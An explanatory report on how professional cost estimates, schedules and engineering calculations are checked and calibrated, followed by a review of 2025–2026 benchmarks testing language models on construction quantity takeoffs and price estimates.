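# Calibration and verification of language model numerical estimates in professional deliverables

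## What a sound estimate, schedule or engineering quantity requires

People in construction, engineering and finance rely on figures that others work out. A cost estimate sets a client's budget, a schedule fixes the week in which a tenant gives up an old lease, and a structural calculation determines how much steel goes into a beam. Many professionals now draft such work with large language models. Anyone who receives a drafted figure can verify it by checking it against the drawing, price list or formula behind it. Until then, they have to decide how far to trust it. This is easier when the stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such statements prove right. Estimators, planners and engineers had conventions for both verification and calibration long before language models existed.

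### Cost estimates

A detailed construction estimate starts with the quantity takeoff, a list of the quantities of material a project needs, measured from its drawings and specifications. The estimator multiplies each quantity by a unit rate, the price of one unit of work or material, and adds up the results. WBDG, an online design guide for the US building industry, ranks this as the most accurate of the four common methods. The table shows this calculation for a concrete floor slab 20 metres long, 10 metres wide and 150 millimetres thick, using invented rates.

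| Item | Quantity | Unit rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, placed | 30 m³ | $250 | $7,500 |
| Reinforcing steel, fixed | 2.4 t | $2,000 | $4,800 |
| Edge formwork | 9 m² | $100 | $900 |
| Allowance for pipe openings not yet drawn | | | $800 |
| Overhead and profit, 20% | | | $2,800 |
| **Base estimate** | | | **$16,800** |
| Contingency, 10% | | | $1,680 |
| **Total** | | | **$18,480** |

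Allowances and contingency are easy to confuse. *Cost Engineering Terminology* (2022), the glossary of AACE International, the main professional association for cost engineers, says an allowance covers requirements that the estimator knows about but cannot yet define, such as pipe openings in a slab that nobody has drawn yet. Contingency covers costs that nobody has identified. AACE also uses "point estimate" as another name for the base estimate, before contingency, whereas in forecasting research it means any single figure given as the best guess.

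Each unit rate is itself an estimate. Labour cost is hours multiplied by an hourly rate that includes wages, benefits, payroll taxes and insurance. Material prices vary with the season, the size of the order and the distance to the site. Published price books help, but WBDG warns against using their prices without adjusting them for the project. A large job in a small town, for instance, draws bidders from elsewhere who charge for travel and lodging. The price guide used in Penn State's *Unit Price Cost Estimating* lists two prices for each item, one bare and one with overhead and profit. An estimator who uses the second price and then adds overhead counts overhead twice.

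One mistake in the takeoff can affect several quantities. Suppose the estimator misreads the slab as 200 millimetres thick. The concrete rises to 40 cubic metres and the formwork to 12 square metres. If the estimator worked out the steel as 80 kilograms per cubic metre of concrete, the steel rises too, and the total becomes $24,288, which is 31% too high. These errors are correlated, meaning they occur together, so they do not cancel.

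A sound estimate therefore includes what a reviewer needs to check it. WBDG, in its companion page on the estimator's job, asks for a quantity survey laid out so that any portion can be checked independently. AACE calls the accompanying document the basis. It records the scope, methods, reference documents, assumptions and exclusions, and gives some indication of the uncertainty. A reviewer who receives only the $18,480 figure can do little more than compare it with similar jobs.

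### Schedules

A schedule divides a project into activities, gives each a duration, and records which activities must finish before others can start. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent activities, and it sets the finish date. Here is the same slab as a schedule, counting working days from zero.

| Activity | Days | Must follow | Earliest start and finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
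| Excavate | 4 | nothing | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Deliver reinforcement | 9 | nothing | 0 to 9 | 0 |
| Build formwork | 2 | excavation | 4 to 6 | 3 |
| Fix reinforcement | 2 | delivery and formwork | 9 to 11 | 0 |
| Pour concrete | 1 | reinforcement | 11 to 12 | 0 |
| Cure | 7 | pouring | 12 to 19 | 0 |

The planner works forward through the network to find the earliest dates, then backward from day 19 to find the latest dates that still allow that finish. An activity's float is the difference between the two, or how long it can slip without delaying the project. Delivery, fixing, pouring and curing have none, so they form the critical path. Excavation and formwork share three days of float. If excavation overruns by five days, it uses up the float, the project finishes on day 21 and the critical path runs through excavation. *Scheduling Basics* (2021), a guide from Florida's transport department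 (FDOT), notes that the critical path often changes in this way during a project.

Leaving out a dependency does more harm than misjudging a duration by a day, and it is harder to see. If the planner forgets that fixing must wait for the delivery, the same durations give a finish on day 16. The chart looks complete and every duration is right, but the delivery now shows seven days of float, which is odd for steel that the whole job depends on. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes unreasonably high float as a sign of missing or invalid logic in its *Ten Best Practices* for schedules. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* adds that artificial date constraints, which are dates typed in by hand, can also spoil the calculation.

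GAO also wants durations to rest on the same historical data and assumptions as the cost estimate, which makes sense because both depend on labour hours. A planner can then simulate the project many times with randomly varied durations to see how much spare time, the schedule's equivalent of contingency, it needs for a chosen level of confidence.

### Engineering calculations

An engineering calculation has inputs, a formula, units, a result and a check. For example, a beam rests freely on a support at each end, spans 6 metres and carries a uniform load of 12 kilonewtons per metre. Its largest bending moment is the load times the span squared, divided by eight, or 12 × 6² ÷ 8 = 54 kilonewton-metres. The units are consistent, since kilonewtons per metre times square metres gives kilonewton-metres. The engineer can check the result independently by taking moments about mid-span. Each support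 pushes up with 36 kilonewtons at a distance of 3 metres, which gives a moment of 108 kilonewton-metres. The load on that half of the beam is also 36 kilonewtons and acts 1.5 metres from mid-span, so it subtracts 54 and leaves 54 kilonewton-metres.

The formula is valid only when its assumptions hold. If the engineer had assumed that both ends were rigidly fixed, the divisor would have been twelve and the largest moment 36 kilonewton-metres, a third too low for the real beam. Checking the arithmetic and units would not have revealed the mistake, because both would have been correct. If the engineer states the assumption about the supports, a reviewer can find the mistake in seconds.

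### How much error a figure may contain

The acceptable error depends on what the figure is for. A rough cost is enough for choosing between three possible sites, but a contractor needs a more accurate one before signing a fixed-price contract. Cost engineers assign each estimate a class, which indicates how developed the design is and how wide an error to expect. *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011) sets out AACE's classes for process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

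| Class | Share of project definition complete | Typical purpose | Low side | High side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 2% | Screening concepts | −20% to −50% | +30% to +100% |
| 4 | 1 to 15% | Feasibility study | −15% to −30% | +20% to +50% |
| 3 | 10 to 40% | Authorising a budget | −10% to −20% | +10% to +30% |
| 2 | 30 to 75% | Control, or bidding | −5% to −15% | +5% to +20% |
| 1 | 65 to 100% | Checking, or bidding | −3% to −10% | +3% to +15% |

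The ranges above date from 2011, and AACE International has since issued a newer revision, *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020). The ranges show how far the actual cost typically differs from an estimate that includes contingency. Christensen and Dysert put the chance that the actual cost falls within the range at about 80%, so it should fall outside about one time in five even when the estimate is properly made. Each end of the range is given as a span because projects of the same class differ. At Class 5, a repeat of a familiar plant may justify −20% to +30%, while new technology may need −50% to +100%.

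An estimate's class depends only on the maturity of the design documents. A language model can turn a one-paragraph brief into two hundred priced line items in a minute. The result looks like a Class 2 estimate, but it is still Class 5 because it is based on one paragraph, and its reader should expect Class 5 errors.

Organisations often simplify the ranges. The City of Winnipeg's *Cost Estimate Classification*, included in a 2026 tender document, gives one fixed range per class, −15% to +20% for Class 2 and −10% to +15% for Class 1. These are the outer limits in the process-plant table. AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022) opposes such fixed ranges. It states that only a risk analysis of the particular project can determine its range, and that the published numbers are not targets. It adds that on complex or badly run projects it is not uncommon for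 the high side to be more than twice the value shown.

### Measuring the miss

Three measures describe the error in a set of estimates. Relative error is the estimate minus the actual value, divided by the actual value. Mean absolute percentage error is the average of the relative errors, ignoring their signs. Bias is the average with the signs kept, so it shows whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

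| Job | Estimate | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80,000 | $100,000 | −20% |
| B | $55,000 | $50,000 | +10% |
| C | $140,000 | $200,000 | −30% |
| D | $48,000 | $40,000 | +20% |

The mean absolute percentage error is 20% and the bias is −5%, so the bias alone understates how far off the individual estimates are. The four estimates total $323,000 against an actual $390,000. This 17% shortfall is much larger than the bias suggests because the largest job had the largest error.

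Studies of cost overruns usually divide the error by the estimate instead of the actual cost, so job C, with a relative error of −30%, counts as a 43% overrun. Percentage errors are larger for overestimates than for underestimates by the same factor. A slipped decimal point can make an answer ten times too large, which is a 900% error, or ten times too small, which is a 90% error.

All of these measures judge single figures. A prediction interval, or stated range, is a range said to contain the true value with a stated probability. If someone's 90% ranges are calibrated, about ninety in a hundred will contain the true value. Coverage is the share of ranges that do. An interval score also penalises ranges that are wider than necessary, since anyone can reach full coverage by giving very wide ones. Overconfidence means giving ranges so narrow that they contain the true value less often than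 stated. In cost work, "80% confidence" has a second meaning. GAO defines the confidence level of an estimate as the probability that the cost will be equal to or less than the estimate, which sets an upper limit but no lower one.

### How far people miss

Professional estimates are often wrong by a wide margin, and a fair judgement of a language model has to account for that. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, examined 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion. Nine in ten cost more than estimated, and costs across the whole sample averaged 28% above the estimates. The paper concluded that honest error could not explain the pattern and that deliberate misstatement by promoters explained it best.

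Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found smaller overruns in Sweden. For all 276 transport projects finished there between 2004 and 2022, the final cost exceeded the estimate at the government's go-ahead decision by 4% on average and 1% at the median, with a standard deviation of 22%. If the errors followed a bell curve, an 80% range would have to reach about 28% either side of the average, slightly wider than the outer limits AACE gives for Class 3. The real distribution has a long tail of large overruns, so the range would have to extend further on the high side. Eliasson also adjusted costs with a construction price index, which removes much of the price growth that an estimator has to guess.

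Early estimates were far less accurate. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first entry in the Swedish national plan and the point at which it was ready to build, although the increase was 20% or less for half the projects. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their choice of starting estimate. Eliasson also disputes that overruns imply dishonesty. An agency that picks projects partly because they look cheap will tend to pick those whose estimates happen to be too low, so the chosen projects will overrun on average even if the estimates for all the candidates were unbiased. An average overrun therefore does not prove that anyone lied, though some estimators may have.

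People's ranges are worse than their point estimates. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of various factual quantities. Before training, the true value fell outside the range roughly 40% of the time, instead of the expected 2% or so.

### Models, agents and harnesses

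A language model can arrive at a number in several ways, each with its own typical errors. A model asked to price a floor slab without working through the calculation answers from memory. Its figure reflects prices in its training text, which may be years old and from another country, and its reply doesn't state the slab thickness it assumes.

A model that reasons in text writes out steps, such as the volume, the rate, the product and the sum, before it answers. This usually improves the answer and gives a reviewer something to follow. But the model generates each digit the same way it generates words, without a calculator, so it can get a long multiplication wrong even when the rest of its reasoning is sensible.

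An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as code, files and spreadsheets. Given the same slab, it can open the drawing, read the dimensions, load the firm's price list and build a spreadsheet whose formulas do the multiplying. Arithmetic slips become rare, but the agent can still use an outdated price list, misread the drawing or leave the last row out of a sum, and these errors are harder to notice in a tidy workbook.

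The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and files. The same model can do well in a harness that lets it run code and enlarge a drawing, and badly in one that provides only a text box. A test score therefore applies to the model and harness together. A product name alone does not show which kind of system produced a figure, because the same chat service may answer one question from memory and run code for the next.

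## Counting quantities and choosing prices for cost estimates

A cost estimate multiplies quantities by unit rates, so a model drafting one can get either input wrong before it does any arithmetic. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare a system's quantities with a professional's, line by line, but studies of prices mostly test whether answers are consistent or complete, not whether the prices are right.

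### What a takeoff demands

The estimator first reads the dimensions, often adding up several shorter ones to get the length of a wall because the floor plan doesn't give the total. Next, the estimator checks the sheets against each other, because a section drawing shows the wall's layers and a note elsewhere may change them. The estimator then applies conventions that the drawings leave out. In North American houses, wall studs usually stand 16 inches apart, plasterboard comes in sheets of 4 by 8 feet, and builders buy roofing by its sloping area, although the plan shows the roof flat. A roof that rises 12 inches for every 12 inches of run has 41% more surface than its footprint.

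*Handoff-H1* (Chicelli, Alves and colleagues, 2026) comes from Handoff, which sells estimating software to residential contractors. From the drawings of one house, the company's system listed 264 exterior wall studs, 528 feet of top plate (the timber along the top of a wall), 1,340 square feet of ceiling plasterboard and 2,235 square feet of metal roofing. None of these numbers appears on the floor plan. The first two seem to follow a rule of thumb of one stud per foot of wall. If the top plate is doubled, 528 feet of it means 264 feet of wall, and so 264 studs. Counting by stud spacing alone would give 199. The extra studs go to corners, doors and windows, so a model that uses the spacing but not the rule would list about a quarter too few.

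A single label can also produce lines in several trades, the branches of work into which estimators divide a building. In Handoff's example, the label on one round concrete footing produces a count of tube forms and separate volumes for the concrete, the compacted fill underneath and the excavation.

A model can fail at any of these steps, and the failures look different in the finished list. An omitted item lowers the total without leaving a visible gap. Double counting tends to happen when the same door appears on more than one sheet. Chicelli and colleagues saw this when they tried Bluebeam Max, a drawing-review program whose assistant runs on Anthropic's Claude. The assistant worked on one page at a time, so it counted some doors twice and missed quantities on other pages. When they asked for a complete takeoff, it either declined or requested the geometry it lacked, which is better than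 inventing quantities. Handoff, which reported the trial, sells a rival product and describes the trial only in outline. A wrong specification can make the price wrong even when the quantity is right, for example when the list contains ordinary plasterboard for a bathroom that needs the moisture-resistant kind.

Text search does not solve the problem of working with many drawing sheets. According to *AEC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on construction documents, text search cannot reach much of the information, so agents often retrieve incomplete or wrong context and later steps compound the error.

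A system can also misread a drawing's scale. If it reads a sheet drawn at 1/8 inch to the foot as 1/4 inch to the foot, it will calculate every length at half its true value and every area at a quarter.

### A benchmark of complete house takeoffs

Chicelli and colleagues built TakeoffBench-V1 to test all of this together, and published it in August 2026 alongside their own system, Handoff-H1. The benchmark has 10 complete drawing sets from real residential projects. Handoff paid independent estimators with at least five years' experience to do a takeoff of each set, and its own construction experts then audited and corrected the results by hand. A takeoff became the answer key once at least two of these experts and two independent estimators had accepted it. Of the 2,009 lines in the ten keys, scoring uses the 1,348 for primary materials such as framing timber and concrete. It leaves out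 labour and small items such as fasteners, which depend largely on each estimator's preference.

Every system starts from the PDF of the drawings and returns items, quantities and units for nine trades. A language model, GPT-5.5, then matches this list against the key. The first score is the share of key items for which the system produced a match. The paper calls it coverage, but it has nothing to do with the coverage of stated ranges, so "item coverage" is a safer name. An item with the wrong specification does not match and therefore counts as missing. The second score, Precision@25%, is the share of matched items whose quantity lies within 25% of the key. The composite combines the two:

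composite = (item coverage)^0.4 × (Precision@25%)^0.6

Handoff-H1 reached 86.1% item coverage and 78.8% precision, so its composite score is 0.861^0.4 × 0.788^0.6, or 81.6%. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a system that lists only one item scores poorly even if it gets that item right. All figures in the table are percentages.

| System | Composite | Item coverage | Precision@25% | Found and within 25% (approx.) |
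|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff-H1 | 81.6 | 86.1 | 78.8 | 68 |
| Independent estimators | 77.6 | 65.5 | 87.9 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 61.4 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58.6 | 72.3 | 51.3 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.6 | 67.4 | 48.0 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.9 | 72.2 | 44.7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.6 | 46.7 | 40.0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.7 | 26.7 | 44.7 | 12 |

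The last column is the product of the two scores before it, and shows roughly how much of the key a system both found and measured acceptably. Claude Fable 5, the best of the seven general models, did this for about two lines in five.

The general models' main weakness was measurement. Four of the seven found a larger share of the items than the estimators did, but even the best got only 53% of its matched quantities within the tolerance, compared with 88% for the estimators. In Chicelli and colleagues' scores, item coverage exceeded precision for six of the seven models, although they write that it did for all seven. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which missed nearly three-quarters of the items.

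A tolerance of 25% is generous for areas and lengths. Chicelli and colleagues chose it because estimators who remeasure their own work often differ from their first result by up to 10%, and a tight limit would have counted that ordinary variation as errors. But a line that is 24% too high counts as correct, though it falls outside even the widest range AACE gives for a Class 2 estimate, the kind used for control or bidding. For small counts the same tolerance is strict, since counting four doors instead of three is an error of 33%.

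The results by trade show where the measurement fails. These are composite scores, with the trades ordered from Fable 5's best to its worst.

| System | Plumbing | Electrical | Windows and doors | Insulation | Roofing | Framing | Concrete | Drywall | Siding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff-H1 | 94 | 81 | 88 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 72 | 85 | 65 |
| Estimators | 89 | 85 | 89 | 62 | 69 | 71 | 72 | 61 | 82 |
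| Fable 5 | 90 | 70 | 69 | 68 | 64 | 54 | 54 | 52 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 | 89 | 69 | 66 | 65 | 60 | 49 | 51 | 54 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 89 | 68 | 68 | 53 | 62 | 38 | 45 | 56 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 51 | 55 | 53 | 43 | 57 | 50 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 72 | 66 | 46 | 56 | 39 | 46 | 45 | 49 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 65 | 57 | 44 | 34 | 31 | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 | 57 | 47 | 33 | 32 | 29 | 25 | 29 | 26 |

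Plumbing is the easiest trade for most systems because it consists largely of fixtures they can count. Framing and drywall are much harder because systems must derive the quantities from wall lengths, ceiling areas and details on other sheets. No general model scored above 57 on either. The estimators also did poorly on drywall, but because they tended to skip joists, rafters and beams, as well as items that only a detail drawing mentions, such as reinforcing bar or a required thickness of plasterboard. On insulation they scored lower than both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Their composite scores varied by more than thirty points between drawing sets, while Handoff-H1's varied by no more than nine.

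Handoff-H1 gets its advantage from the components around its language model. Purpose-built vision models first detect and measure rooms, walls, doors and fixtures on each drawing sheet. A knowledge base written by construction experts supplies the conventions. Separate agents then take off quantities for different scopes of work, and a verification pass checks the assembled list against the drawings for missed items and implausible quantities. Handoff does not disclose its prompts or which models it uses, and the paper reports no tests with individual components removed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much each component contributes.

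### How far to trust the vendor's result

Handoff built the benchmark, audited the answer key and sells the winning system. This conflict of interest matters most where estimators follow different conventions, such as whether a dimension includes the thickness of the adjoining wall. Handoff's experts settled such questions in the key, and the company's knowledge base contains conventions of the same kind. Its system is therefore likely to agree with the key where a general model makes a different but defensible choice. The paper mentions no separate drawings for development, so it is unclear whether Handoff tuned its system on the ten sets it reports results for.

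Handoff-H1's lead over the human estimators is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. It scored higher on six of the ten sets, and a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time. The human reference is one professional takeoff per set. The lead also depends on the weights in the formula. With the average scores above, the estimators would lead if precision had more than about 71% of the weight instead of 60%. A contractor who worries more about ordering the wrong amount than about missing a line might reasonably choose such a weight.

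Handoff's 20-point lead over the best general model is harder to explain away, but the company has published two versions of it. Its July 2026 launch post reported eight general models scoring between 50% and 56% and put the gap at 30 points. The August paper reports seven models scoring between 35% and 61%. Handoff's own score is 81.6% in both. Its sales page *Stop Spending Your Nights Counting Materials* wrongly calls the benchmark "independent".

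In Handoff's favour, the paper reports the trades where its system lost, the scoring software is public, and researchers can request the drawings and keys. Until someone outside the company repeats the test, the finding to rely on is that general models tend to locate items but misjudge their quantities.

### Reading words and counting symbols

Other studies isolate the visual part of the task. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 120 floor plans as single images and asked how many doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets each contained. The prompt included detailed rules, such as counting a double door as two and a row of touching windows as one. The table shows how often the three best models got the count exactly right, and their mean absolute percentage error on the two hardest classes.

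| Model | Doors exact | Windows exact | Bedrooms exact | Toilets exact | Mean error, doors | Mean error, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 34% | 89% | 82% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 27% | 91% | 76% | 20% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 16% | 91% | 76% | 31% | 37% |

The other seven models counted the doors correctly on 9% to 12% of plans. In a second test, with 192 questions about 21 drawings, the best systems scored up to 95% on questions that required reading text. Kondratenko and colleagues suggest that bedrooms and toilets are easier to count because drawings usually label them with words. A door appears as an arc and a gap in a line, and the way it is drawn varies between drafting offices.

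These results seem to contradict TakeoffBench, where windows and doors were among the easier trades, but differences between the tests probably explain this. TakeoffBench accepted quantities within 25% and gave the models whole drawing sets, which often include a schedule that lists doors and windows in a table. A model that can read the schedule has little need to recognise the symbols. AECV-Bench showed one image and required the exact number. The danger is that when a renovation sketch or an early design has no schedule, the model will present its count just as confidently.

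The models in AECV-Bench date from late 2025, and newer ones read drawings far better. In *CivilCADBench*, a November 2026 benchmark on civil engineering drawing sets, GPT-6 Astra answered 96.1% of a set of questions correctly when given a few relevant sheets and 94.5% when it had to search the full drawing set, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, fell from 40.0% to 8.2%. But when a design change required revised drawings, the two GPT-6 models tested removed 81% to 82% of the values that had become wrong and wrote only 48% to 49% of the new values correctly. The mid-2026 models in TakeoffBench also found items more reliably than they quantified them, so better reading has probably not closed this gap.

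The oldest of these benchmarks, *CEQuest* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2025), tests knowledge more than reading. It asked five models, all now well out of date, 164 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about drawings and estimating. Scores ranged from 62% for the small Gemma 3 to 75% for GPT-4.1. In one question, the correct volume for a concrete slab was 5.33 cubic yards, and three of the models chose 5. Their arithmetic was fine, but the order would have been too small. Estimators round concrete up because running short halfway through a pour is a bigger problem than having some left over.

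### Systems that measure with fixed rules

One way to deal with language models' weak measurement is to have other software do the measuring. Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei (2026), in *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection*, use fixed geometric rules to extract lines, work out the scale and detect members on structural framing plans. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then reviews the result and may propose corrections, but the software accepts them only after further checks. They explain that at a scale of 1:100 a displacement of 0.3 metres is only 3 millimetres on paper, which a model cannot judge reliably from a shrunken image.

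Their test used 100 computer-generated plans, half of which they held back until they had frozen the rules. On the held-back half, the estimated scale was within 0.1% of the true one for every drawing. The system found 88.6% of the beams, and 99.0% of the beams it reported were real. For columns, the figures were 92.2% and 99.7%. Its errors are mostly omissions, so a reviewer would do better to look for missing members than to check the ones in the list. Because one program generated both halves, the results do not show how well the rules would work on drawings from an office with different drafting habits.

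Togal AI, a commercial takeoff product, also measures with computer vision, not a language model. *Testing AI Accuracy in Quantity Takeoff* (Sadeh, Geloso and Todorov, 2026) compares its takeoff with a contractor's for a two-storey, 16,000-square-foot university building. The comparison covers 15 areas, 13 counts and one length, and the table shows a selection of these 29 items.

| Item | Contractor | Togal AI | Difference |
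|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, ten types together | 46 | 46 | 0% |
| Doors, type F | 22 | 20 | −9% |
| Doors, type G | 6 | 10 | +67% |
| Carpet | 5,399 sq ft | 5,173 sq ft | −4% |
| Stone cladding | 520 sq ft | 589 sq ft | +13% |
| Ceiling tile, type 3 | 932 sq ft | 827 sq ft | −11% |
| Wall base | 12,978 ft | 2,699 ft | −79% |

Togal AI matched 11 of the 13 counts exactly. Its areas were low for 12 of 15 items, with a median difference of −3.4%, and Sadeh and colleagues found this shortfall statistically significant. A small, steady bias is less of a problem than scattered errors because an estimator who knows about it can correct for it. The door counts are more worrying. Togal AI counted two too few of one type and four too many of another, so it probably assigned some doors to the wrong type, and a reviewer who compared only the totals would see a difference of two, 28 against 30.

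The largest discrepancy may be the contractor's mistake rather than Togal AI's. Wall base is the strip along the foot of a wall, so its length should be close to the combined perimeter of the rooms. The contractor's 12,978 feet would mean that the rooms in this 16,000-square-foot space average about five feet square. Togal AI's figure implies rooms of about 24 feet square, which suits a building of classrooms and laboratories. If the contractor's number is 2,978 with a stray 1 in front, Togal AI was 9% low, in line with its other measurements. Sadeh and colleagues do not raise this possibility. They left the item out of their tests by unit because it was the only item measured by length. Benchmarks of this kind measure agreement with a person's takeoff, which may contain errors.

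### Why a price from memory can be wrong

The drawings fix a quantity, but a unit rate depends on when and where someone buys the work and on what the price includes. A model that answers from memory usually omits all three.

A price that a model remembers can be out of date, and it is hard to tell how old it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports which years were implied by models' answers about 18 facts that change over time, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. No model's answers all implied the same year, and the implied years were well before the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. The test did not include prices, but prices also change over time, and there is no reason to expect a model to recall them more consistently. An estimate may therefore combine concrete and steel rates from different years.

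Estimators usually correct an old rate with a price index, which requires knowing the rate's date. If prices rise 5% a year, for example, a three-year-old rate is 14% too low. An estimator who doesn't know the date can't make this correction, and if the rates in an estimate come from different dates, no single factor works for all of them. Even a current rate needs adjusting if the purchase is a year or two away. *A Granular Framework for Construction Material Price Forecasting* (2025) proposes making this adjustment with statistical forecasts for individual materials, in place of the rough escalation allowance that estimators often add.

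Region and type of contractor matter as much as date, so a usable rate has to specify all three. *Japan Construction Cost Database* (Oga, 2026) is an open table of 2026 trade prices for renovation in the Kanto region around Tokyo. It lists separate margins for sole proprietors, mid-sized firms, large firms and national chains, and is updated quarterly against a Bank of Japan price index. A model asked what exterior painting costs per square metre typically gives one figure or a range with none of this information.

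The third problem is scope, meaning what the price includes. "Concrete, per cubic metre" can mean material delivered to the gate, or material placed and finished by a crew. The floor slab in the first section has a placed rate of $250. If a model instead recalls a delivery-only rate of $150, the concrete line falls from $7,500 to $4,500. After overhead and contingency, the total falls from $18,480 to $14,520, which is 21% too low, although the quantity and the arithmetic are correct and $150 is a real price for delivered concrete.

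Published prices also vary in how complete they are. *A Parametric, Geometry-Aware Residential Construction Cost Estimation Model for Ghana* (2026) reports that informal contractors' quotations in Ghana systematically leave out parts of the work, and attributes failed housebuilding projects to these omissions. A typical price taken from such quotations, whether by a person or by a model trained on them, will be too low to cover the whole house.

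Unusual work may not have a typical price. Handoff's *What AI takeoff software can read on your plans* gives the example of a $200,000 custom deck with a roof. The software can measure the deck, but Handoff tells contractors to load their own catalogues and rates because a national average will not reflect what their suppliers charge.

### What models answer when asked for a price

Oga (2026), in *A Demand-Side Benchmark for Consumer-Facing Construction Cost Questions*, asked three models 40 Japanese renovation questions, phrased as a homeowner would ask them. Oga calculated the span of each answer by dividing the largest price mentioned by the smallest. An answer with fewer than two prices has no span.

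| Model and settings | Answers with a span | Median span | Answers spanning more than 10× | Largest span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a length limit | 27 of 40 | 5× | 8 | 1,400× |
| GPT-5.5, default settings | 39 of 40 | 10× | 17 | 300× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default settings | 33 of 40 | 15× | 18 | 250× |

The span overstates how uncertain the answers are. It includes every price in an answer, so adding prices can widen the span but never narrow it. The answer with the 1,400× span gave a rate of 10,000 yen per square metre and a project total of 14 million yen, which do not conflict. The span does reflect how much work is left to the homeowner, who has to sort rates, components and totals into something comparable with a quotation. None of the answers gave an amount above which the homeowner should question a quotation.

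Oga also asked the first 20 questions five times each. GPT-5.5's span changed between runs on 19 of them, and the span's standard deviation ranged from 0.25 to 26.2 across questions. Oga also repeated four broad questions, and the span varied more on three of them. For the cost of repairing a roof leak, the median span was 200× with a standard deviation of 78. The exception was the cost of renovating a 30-year-old detached house, where the median was 44× and the standard deviation 9.

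These figures measure variation in the span, not in the main price. If one run adds a small unit rate that another omits, the span increases sharply while the main price stays the same. The study therefore shows that a second run can give a homeowner a different set of prices, but it does not measure how much the main price changes. Someone could measure that by marking the main price in each of the raw answers, which are public. Handoff says in its launch post that most AI tools give takeoffs that vary by 50% to 70% over three runs on the same plans, but it supplies no data.

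Oga sells a cost engine that would compete with language models' renovation estimates. The paper discloses this and leaves the engine out of the comparison. Neither the engine's estimates nor the models' have been checked against actual renovation costs, so homeowners cannot tell from this work whether the middle of a model's range is accurate.

An estimator can repeat Oga's experiment in a few minutes by asking the same price question five times in fresh conversations. Widely differing answers are a good reason to discard the price, but matching answers are a weaker reason to trust it, because a model that has learned one outdated price can repeat it every time.

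### Supplying the prices

Professionals can supply a price list instead of relying on the model's memory. The model then has to match each line of the takeoff to a priced item. In *Modular Chain-of-Thought (CoT) for LLM-Based Conceptual Construction Cost Estimation*, Ghimire, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up this matching problem for a commercial building in Omaha, Nebraska. They exported 46 quantities from a digital building model and prepared two price tables, one with 100 items from the RSMeans price guide and one with 125 items in a simulated company database. Some descriptions matched the quantities exactly, some only resembled them, and some had no counterpart. The two tables also listed different prices for identical items.

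With a plain prompt, GPT-4o explained pricing in general terms and gave no rule for choosing between sources. Ghimire and colleagues then wrote long, staged instructions for the model to determine the quantities, look for each item in the company's own cost history, use the external guide only when the history had no match, and check the result against the specification. They call this modular chain-of-thought prompting. The average human rating of the answers rose from 1.91 to 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3.

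The evidence for better estimates is weaker than that improvement suggests. The ratings judged whether answers were complete, correct and in the right stage of the workflow. The automatic scores measured how closely the wording matched an expected answer, and the staged instructions contained 40 example responses, so the wording was almost certain to move closer. The paper bases its claim of statistical significance on a test that treats five text-similarity measures as five separate observations. It reports no error in dollars for any item. GPT-4o is also an old model. The order of sources is the part worth keeping, because a reviewer can check whether a price came from the company's history, the guide or neither.

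Brelih, Krvina and Klinc (2026), in *Potential of Large Language Models for Construction Quotation Workflows*, used real quotations from a firm that carries out geotechnical investigations (drilling and testing the ground before construction). An engineer at the firm reads a client's email describing a project, chooses services from a catalogue, decides the quantity of each and takes the prices from an internal list. The researchers collected 596 pairs of enquiries and approved quotations, and used 120 of them to test models on choosing the services and quantities.

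| Model | Proposed services that the engineer also quoted | Engineer's services that the model proposed | F1 | Quantity accuracy | Seconds per enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with attachments | 43% | 65% | 50% | 15% | 133 |
| GPT-5, email only | 43% | 63% | 49% | 13% | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 55% | 48% | 11% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1, email only | 41% | 52% | 42% | 10% | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 with attachments | 38% | 38% | 33% | 8% | 19 |
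| QwQ 32B, trained on the firm's quotations | 21% | 17% | 18% | 5% | 145 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score. Even for the best configuration, more than half of the proposed services were not in the engineer's quote, and at best 15% of its quantities were right. Attachments helped GPT-5 slightly but made GPT-4.1 worse, perhaps because it missed the relevant lines in long documents.

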